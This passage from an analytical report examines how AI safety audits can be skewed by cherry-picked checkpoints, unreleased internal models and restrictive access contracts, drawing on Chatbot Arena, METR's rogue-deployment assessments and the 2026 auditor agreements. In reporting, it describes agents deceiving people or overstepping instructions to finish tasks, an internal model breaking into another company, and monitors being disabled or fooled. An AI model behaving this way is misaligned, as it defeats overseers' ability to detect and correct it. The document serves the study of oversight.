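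Selection can improve the evidence, depending on the distribution of the noise, the random error in each measurement. Let F be the noise's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the error falls below each value. When the evaluator sees one measurement, equal to the quality plus noise, selecting it from a larger batch always helps if −log F is logconcave (its logarithm curves downwards) and always hurts if −log F is logconvex (its logarithm curves upwards). Selection therefore helps when the noise is normal and hurts when it is exponential, a distribution with a long upper tail. It makes no difference with Gumbel noise, which lies on the boundary between the two conditions.

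Suppose safe developers average one point higher than unsafe ones on a safety score, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. If an auditor sees one random score per developer and sets the pass mark so that only 5% of unsafe developers pass, 74% of safe developers fail. If each developer instead submits the best of ten scores, and the auditor raises the pass mark to keep the 5%, 55% of safe developers fail. With exponential noise of the same standard deviation, switching to the best of ten slightly raises the share of safe developers who fail, from 86.4% to 86.9%.

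When the noise is normally distributed, picking the best score makes it easier to tell safe developers from unsafe ones, because very high values are rare and the best scores bunch together. The best of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with 1 for a single score. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the best result from an ever larger batch would eventually reveal the underlying quality exactly. With exponential noise, the best of ten varies more than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

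All this assumes the auditor knows about the selection. An auditor who mistook the best of ten scores for a random one and left the pass mark unchanged would pass 40% of unsafe developers instead of 5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) state the main result for selection that the evaluator anticipates, and treat uncertain and unanticipated selection as extensions.

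The auditor also needs to know how the developer chose the sample. Di Tillio and colleagues find that with normally distributed noise, the evaluator gains from seeing the highest results in a batch but loses if the sample contains only results above a fixed threshold. A developer that offers a checkpoint only after it has cleared an internal safety screen is closer to the second case.

These results apply best to repeated measurements of one thing, such as many runs of the same checkpoint. They apply less well when Ashdown chooses among models that really differ, because the auditor can then infer little about the others from the best model's score. To reset the pass mark, the auditor also needs to know how many candidates Ashdown chose from, which is hard to find out without a register.

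### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI comes from a ranking of chatbots' capabilities, not a safety audit. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57% of their contests, excluding ties.

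In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena under code names, and could then publish only the one they preferred. To count the variants, they collected 5,864 contests between models from January to March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten variants on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven. They found none from university labs.

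A model's answer about who made it is not fully reliable. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Another 14 variants remained unidentified. But LMArena, in its reply, disputed several of the study's other claims and not the count of 27 variants, so that figure is probably about right.

Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to LMArena that the site showed its models too rarely. Their central mathematical point holds whether or not one trusts them. If a company enters two or more variants whose scores depend even partly on chance, the highest score will on average exceed the score of a single entry.

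The size of the gain in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average true score of 1,200, and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with the simulation. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its maker could test several variants and publish the best, while the stronger family had a single entry.

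When the method was also tried on the real site, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different late candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. But a company that may publish whichever copy scored higher can still benefit from that noise.

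The two sides give fairly similar estimates of how much luck raises the best score among many tests. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points, using the formula σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of one score (6.34 points) and N is the number of variants. The formula overestimates the gain at this N, and the exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14 points. A model with a 14-point lead wins about 52% of contests. Both sides agree that the gain shrinks towards zero as the number of votes grows.

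LMArena's operators and Singh and colleagues disagree about how to treat true differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out the operators' technical objections, argues that the simulation fails to separate luck from finding a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena adds that the researchers chose the spread of true scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the result. An appendix by Singh and colleagues separates the two effects. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they estimate that testing 50 variants gains about 56 points, nearly all of which would remain however many new votes were collected.

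LMArena is right that this lasting gain is not an error, provided the company releases the variant it picked, because the score then describes the product accurately. The score can still mislead anyone who uses the ranking to compare companies' general skill, if one company entered the best of 27 variants and another tested only one. LMArena says any company may test as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew this.

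Meta did not release the variant it had picked for LMArena. That variant, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned it to appeal to human voters, and users noticed that the public release of Maverick lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

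LMArena then scored the public version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the news site AINews. LMArena had to test the public version to find this out. Voters really did prefer the experimental version, so more votes on it could not have revealed that the public one was weaker.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. He was leaving Meta and painted a grim picture of its AI work, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he may not be impartial, but his account fits what happened with Maverick.

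LMArena's September 2025 policy deals with part of the problem. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, and if LMArena collected votes on a model before its release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes act as a retest, which removes the advantage a variant gained from lucky early votes. LMArena had first planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel. Companies may still test several variants in private, and LMArena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time.

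A company can also learn what voters like by testing repeatedly. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard does not represent the live site because it uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge. The experiment still shows that training can greatly improve a model's result on one test without making the model better in general. A developer who sees a safety auditor's test often enough could likewise end up with a checkpoint that does well on the test but is no safer in use.

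### Whether it has happened in a safety audit

There appears to be no documented case of a developer deliberately giving a safety auditor an unusually favourable version. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same model would prevent developers from cherry-picking good runs, but one of the two works they cite for this, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, is about a ranking rather than a safety audit. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 probably made the released model look worse, and UK AISI published higher results for Claude Mythos Preview after getting access to the newer checkpoint.

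A developer that wants early warning of a dangerous fault defeats its own purpose if it sends auditors a checkpoint without the fault. Developers are more tempted to send such a checkpoint when the audit comes just before a release and is mainly meant to reassure customers or regulators.

The lack of known cases in which a developer gave safety auditors an unrepresentative model is weak evidence that this does not happen, because such a case would be hard to discover. On Chatbot Arena, outsiders could question the private variants, and anyone could download the released Llama 4 Maverick and compare its answers with the experimental version's. An auditor who receives one checkpoint of a closed model has nothing to compare it with.

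## Models used inside companies before release

An auditor can draw a fair sample from the models a company offers, describe it accurately, and still miss the company's most dangerous model because the company never offered it. Statisticians call this a failure of coverage. The pool, which is the set of models the auditor samples from, has good coverage if it includes every model the auditor's conclusion is about.

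Suppose Ashdown lets its auditor draw checkpoints of the public model at random. This removes the selection bias, but however large the sample, it can't include either of the two internal-only models. If the public model does something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, the internal-only models do so in 10 out of 1,000, and the internal-only models handle 30% of all tasks, then the company-wide rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 1,000, but the auditor reports 1. In general, the error is u(p − q), where u is the share of tasks handled by models outside the pool the auditor samples from, p is the rate for models in the pool, and q is the rate for the others. The average may also be the wrong measure. If a single accident could be a disaster, the auditor needs to know about the worst models, which here are outside the pool.

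Leaving out internal models has already affected the public debate about how fast Anthropic's AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that included scores for unreleased models. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument untenable. The estimate itself changed less, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9, a difference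 well within the confidence interval.

A gap in coverage does less harm when readers know where it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The argument covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so readers could see that it did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later.

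### The argument against testing only the release candidate

In January 2025 METR objected to safety policies that centre on testing a model just before its public release. Its argument, in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can cause serious harm while its developer is training it or using it internally.
2. Release testing starts after that period has begun.
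3. Release testing therefore cannot catch the harm that comes before it.

METR describes three routes to such harm. Thieves could steal the model's weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or AI agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. Agents might do this even during training. METR argues that a check before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger from those products is to the customer. It thinks powerful AI has more in common with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

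Apollo Research takes a similar view. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026).

METR gave reasons for the first premise of its argument but no actual cases. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, the model responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation with its safeguards lowered. OpenAI took a week to realise what had happened and has since permanently deactivated the model. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

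The first premise is therefore true, at least for harm on the scale of a break-in at another company. An auditor who tested only release candidates would not have examined this model, because OpenAI retired it instead of releasing it. The incident provides no evidence about theft or misuse by employees, and it was much less severe than the catastrophes METR had in mind.

The incident also makes earlier testing look like a less simple remedy. The model caused the damage during a test, and an outside auditor running a similar test might have had a similar accident. Hobbhahn wrote that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal evaluations. Another expert told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which developers test models) and monitoring all help, but that none solves the underlying problem. Early testing can reduce the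 risk only if someone contains and supervises the model during the test.

The second premise holds for many outside tests, which until recently often came shortly before release, though not for all testing. OpenAI gave auditors early checkpoints of GPT-5, and Anthropic's own staff test snapshots throughout training. But a checkpoint that reaches an auditor a few weeks before release still comes late if the company's employees have worked with the model for months. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. None of them was public when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training.

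Anthropic's staff used unreleased models heavily. Those who worked with the most capable one told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and it may be much too high because people are poor judges of their own productivity. It still suggests that the model did a great deal of work before any release test.

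Apollo Research warns that systems used internally may have weaker safety constraints than public ones, and broader permission to modify code, run commands and access company resources. If so, an auditor who tested the release version, a chat assistant behind a filter, would learn little about how the same weights behave in the company's own systems, even if the test took place before internal use began.

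If both premises are true, the conclusion holds for harm that happens before the test, but release testing is still useful. METR acknowledges in its footnotes that release tests can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and calls such tests probably necessary but insufficient. An auditor can also learn something about the next model from a release test of the current one. METR, for example, extended its conclusions about GPT-5 to later models that differed only incrementally. Extending conclusions this way is riskier at Anthropic's recent pace, because a model that finishes training in October may differ a good deal from one released publicly in spring.

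Earlier testing cannot fully protect against theft. If a test shows that a model is dangerous to use, the company can stop using it, but the weights still exist. METR notes that thieves could take them even if no further training occurs. The only complete protection is not to train a model that the company cannot secure. METR therefore asks developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones. It also asks them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to monitor that use, and to disclose how they decide whether to train larger models.

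### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A year later, METR was able to examine internal models in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

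Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that METR received information about the models' architecture, private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved, and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements matter because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to write reassuring reasoning.

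METR does not break this down by company and tried not to invite comparisons between the four, so readers can't tell whether one was more forthcoming than another. However, METR did include findings from a separate project at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had initiated. A METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents.

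METR does not say in its executive summary who decided which internal model was the "most capable", or whether METR could check the choice. The companies presumably decided, since they supplied the models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that METR also did not say whether it had tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the month after the window closed.

The choice matters because METR used these models to set an upper limit on what each company's models could do. If a company's most capable model cannot keep a rogue deployment going, its weaker models probably can't either, so METR did not have to test them all. This reasoning fails if the company has a stronger model that it did not supply. METR knew enough about each company's rate of progress that a company would have found it hard to pass off a much weaker model as its best. METR would have been less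 likely to notice if a company had withheld a slightly stronger model that finished training the week before.

A weaker model with less safety training could be more inclined to misbehave than the most capable one. METR reduced this problem by using evidence about many models, including public ones, when it considered what agents might try to do.

METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it looked at how the companies used their agents and ran six benchmarks, four of them its own. It also set the agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

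Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The researcher at Anthropic who acted in place of an AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Current models depend on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what he did.

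METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR limited this conclusion to February and March 2026, and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It published the conclusion nine weeks after that period ended.

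METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, to protect its working relationships. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions, and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions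 except where the report notes otherwise.

Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. This creates the same coverage problem for companies as for models. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without readers knowing. There is no sign that this happened, but letting the worst performers withdraw unannounced can make the remaining group look better than the industry. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants at the start.

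Despite these weaknesses, the pilot let METR put a limit on the risk from models the public had not seen, at four competing companies over the same four weeks, which a release test could not have done. The reliability of that limit depends on which models the companies chose, and readers cannot judge that choice from METR's summary.

### Practical objections

Developers can reasonably object that they produce far too many checkpoints for outsiders to test. Ashdown's public model alone has forty testable versions, and one team spending 20 business days on each would need more than three years. UK AISI has suggested testing when a model's risk is likely to have risen, such as when it beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks, whether during training or later. Risk may also rise after a significant update, the addition of a tool such as web search, or an outside advance that lets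 users get more out of an existing model.

This would make the work manageable, because Ashdown could run a quick benchmark on every checkpoint and call in the auditor only when the score set a record. But a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 alarmed Apollo largely because it obeyed harmful instructions, which a benchmark of general ability would not have revealed. METR's minimum, a test before widespread internal use, doesn't depend on a score and would catch some of these cases.

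The secrecy objection is stronger for internal models than for released ones. A competitor who learned what an unreleased model can do, and how its developer trained it, would learn where the field is heading. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret provides some security. Letting auditors query a model without holding its weights solves part of the problem, and Charnock and colleagues consider that kind of access secure. For the rest, Apollo Research proposes that an independent third party examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion.

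METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic shows both the benefit and the drawback of that solution. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. These are good reasons to withhold evidence from the public, but they would not justify withholding a model from the auditor, and Anthropic did not use them to do so.

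A third objection is that internal models change from week to week, so any finding is out of date before it is published. The three Anthropic models finished training within about four months, which suggests a new model every month or two, with many checkpoints in between. No auditor could write a full report on each. METR responds by assessing the company at regular intervals and dating its conclusions, as it did in spring.

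Regular assessments leave gaps between them, however. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026, and the second covered only Anthropic. The Hugging Face incident fell between them. The spring report had warned that the danger would grow within months, but nobody outside OpenAI could see that the company had left a model unsupervised. Regular assessments would work better combined with UK AISI's trigger points, so that the auditor returns early after a big jump in capability.

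METR considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising for addressing the risk of misaligned AI than assessing a single model at its release. One reason, given by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, is that testing a model alone doesn't measure its opportunity to misbehave, which depends on how secure the company's set-up is. At OpenAI in July, a test of the model might have revealed its skill at hacking, but not that it would take a week for anyone to notice what it was doing. The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 will therefore start with models in training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

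Company-wide assessment is a poor substitute for release tests when the danger comes from customers, because an auditor still has to find out whether the public product will help somebody build a weapon. Assessors also still need to know which models exist. METR's reassuring finding that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment came largely from tests of what the strongest models could do. An assessor who inspected every procedure at Ashdown but didn't know about the model that helps its researchers could reach the same finding and be wrong. This is one reason to give auditors a register of the company's models.

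## What access contracts let auditors see and say

Before auditors start work inside a developer, the two sides agree on what the auditors can examine, whom they can talk to and what they can publish. Even an auditor who knows about all of a company's models may have no right to examine some of them, or to publish what it finds. These terms have legitimate purposes, but some can keep evidence from the auditor, and others can keep evidence the auditor has seen out of the published report.

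### The agreements of 2026

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which it announced in October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, first-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove information from their reports, and they may publicly challenge the removals. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

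METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because it chose METR, while banks cannot choose their inspectors. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after its current review.

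OpenAI began with a smaller trial. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at the company examining the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Afterwards they gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary.

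OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations that signed agreements with it in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for this work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, as thezvi also observes.

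The other agreements differ in how much the auditors can see, and even more in what they can publish.

| Agreement | What auditors may examine | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow subject | Anthropic approves the whole report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Auditors may challenge them publicly | No approval needed |
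| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow categories only; METR may challenge them publicly | No approval needed |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code and documentation, and some technical staff | Sensitive information; auditors may not disclose that OpenAI removed anything | Broad summary only |
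| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, to check four claims | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Two reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions | Nothing about internal-only models |

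### Models in scope and later requests

Limiting an audit to certain models keeps unfinished work secret, saves staff time and makes the question narrow enough for a small team to answer. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. But a developer that decides alone which results are meaningful can steer auditors away from the models most likely to cause trouble.

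METR's first phase at OpenAI covers a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to the terms thezvi quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest such run to date, including failures the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded. METR decides what to investigate within the run.

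METR can therefore follow the model through training, as a developer's own testers can. OpenAI also appears to have picked the run for its size rather than the model's behavior, which makes cherry-picking less likely. But a company may watch its largest run more closely than its smaller ones, and METR cannot check whether the smaller runs went as well. At Ashdown, similar terms would give the auditor all ten checkpoints of the public model but neither of the internal-only models.

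METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face break-in as an example, and had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits its work to four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules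 of access". In the first stage, Apollo will receive selected models and checkpoints, training data, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

Precise claims are useful because both sides know in advance what would disprove them. However, Apollo will find it hard to confirm the claim about internal use. One attempt at subversion would disprove it, but finding none among the selected models and flagged behaviour would not rule out attempts by other models or attempts the monitors missed. Apollo's work on whether OpenAI could detect such reasoning should give some idea of how much the monitors miss.

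A short visit can limit an audit as much as a restricted list of models can. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even with every relevant file, they would have missed things that a longer visit would have revealed.

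Auditors often learn what access they need only after they have begun, so it matters who decides on later requests. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI needs some control over this, because an auditor with an unlimited right to more access could occupy its engineers indefinitely. But a refusal halfway through an audit is more worrying than a limit agreed at the start, because by then the developer may know what the auditor has found and can block the next step.

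Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to avoid refusing requests, much as Ashdown would have a reason to avoid a known gap in a list of checkpoints. The protection covers only what Transluce knows to ask for, so it would not help with a model that nobody at OpenAI had mentioned.

### Staff, witnesses and money

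Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. According to CNA, AI companies worry that outside evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". These precautions are ordinary, but a developer could use its approval right to keep out the auditor most likely to find a particular kind of fault. Auditors could guard against this by reporting how many people the developer rejected and why.

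Control over which employees may speak is a bigger problem, because employees know things that aren't written down. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, says that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo Research may talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

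Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps keep the public from taking an employee's mistake as a fact about OpenAI, since an engineer may misremember an incident or describe a safeguard that the company has since replaced. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm reassuring remarks faster than embarrassing ones.

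Terms like these can reinforce each other. Suppose Ashdown limits its auditor to the public model, and an engineer who is not on the approved list wants to tell the auditor that the internal coding model has been deleting its own logs. The auditor must first inform Ashdown, which may discourage the engineer from talking. If they do talk and Ashdown declines to confirm the story, the auditor can't publish this serious fault without establishing it independently, and it can't test the coding model because that model is out of scope.

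If OpenAI declines an attestation, Apollo can still say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. In Ashdown's case, readers would know that something was missing, though not that it concerned deleted logs. OpenAI also says that assessors may ask to talk to employees who are not on the list.

Anthropic, by contrast, encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. An employee may still hesitate to criticise the company to outsiders, but doesn't have to ask permission or wait for the auditor to report the conversation.

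Money is less of a problem in these agreements because several auditors take none. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment at Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

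Payment from developers would let auditors with few donors do more work, but it could also tempt them to soften a report so that the developer hires them again. Refusing payment removes only part of the temptation, since an unpaid auditor also wants to be invited back. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can meet the financial condition but not fully the operational one, because it works on the company's laptops and runs its tests on the company's systems. Whoever supplies the computing power also decides how many tests the auditor can run.

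The rule about equity matters because an auditor that a developer might one day buy has much more at stake than a consulting fee. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Redaction and disclosure

Redaction lets an auditor study secret material and still publish a conclusion, so developers would probably grant less access if redaction were banned. Its effect on readers depends mainly on what the developer may remove and whether the auditor may tell readers that something was removed.

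An invented example shows the value of telling readers when a report has been redacted. Suppose auditors write 100 reports, 20 of which describe a serious fault. Developers redact the fault from 10 of those 20, and redact real trade secrets from 20 of the other 80. Readers then see 90 reports that look clean, 10 of which hide a fault. If auditors can't disclose redactions, readers should put the chance of a hidden fault in each of the 90 at 11%. If auditors do disclose them, readers can tell that 60 of the 90 have no redactions and so hide no fault, and that the chance for each of the other 30 is 33%.

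In the METR and Redwood pilot, the two organisations could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and they could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected greater transparency in future. The later agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce are more transparent, because both organisations can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

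During METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

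Anthropic made heavy redactions but left METR's conclusions in place, including one that contradicted the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July 2026 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report, so Anthropic could have cited confidentiality to demand extensive cuts.

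The redactions limited what readers could check. The Indian Express reports that METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it. Outside experts can't propose a better interpretation of evidence they haven't seen, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. That is a reason for some caution even if METR was entirely honest.

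METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a good model for other auditors, but it cannot always work, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

These reports do not test the narrower redaction terms that Anthropic announced in October. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. If Anthropic interprets "narrowly defined" strictly, a report under the new terms should contain more evidence. If a similar amount is missing, METR can publicly question each redaction, and readers will have reason to doubt that the categories are narrow.

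### Permission to publish

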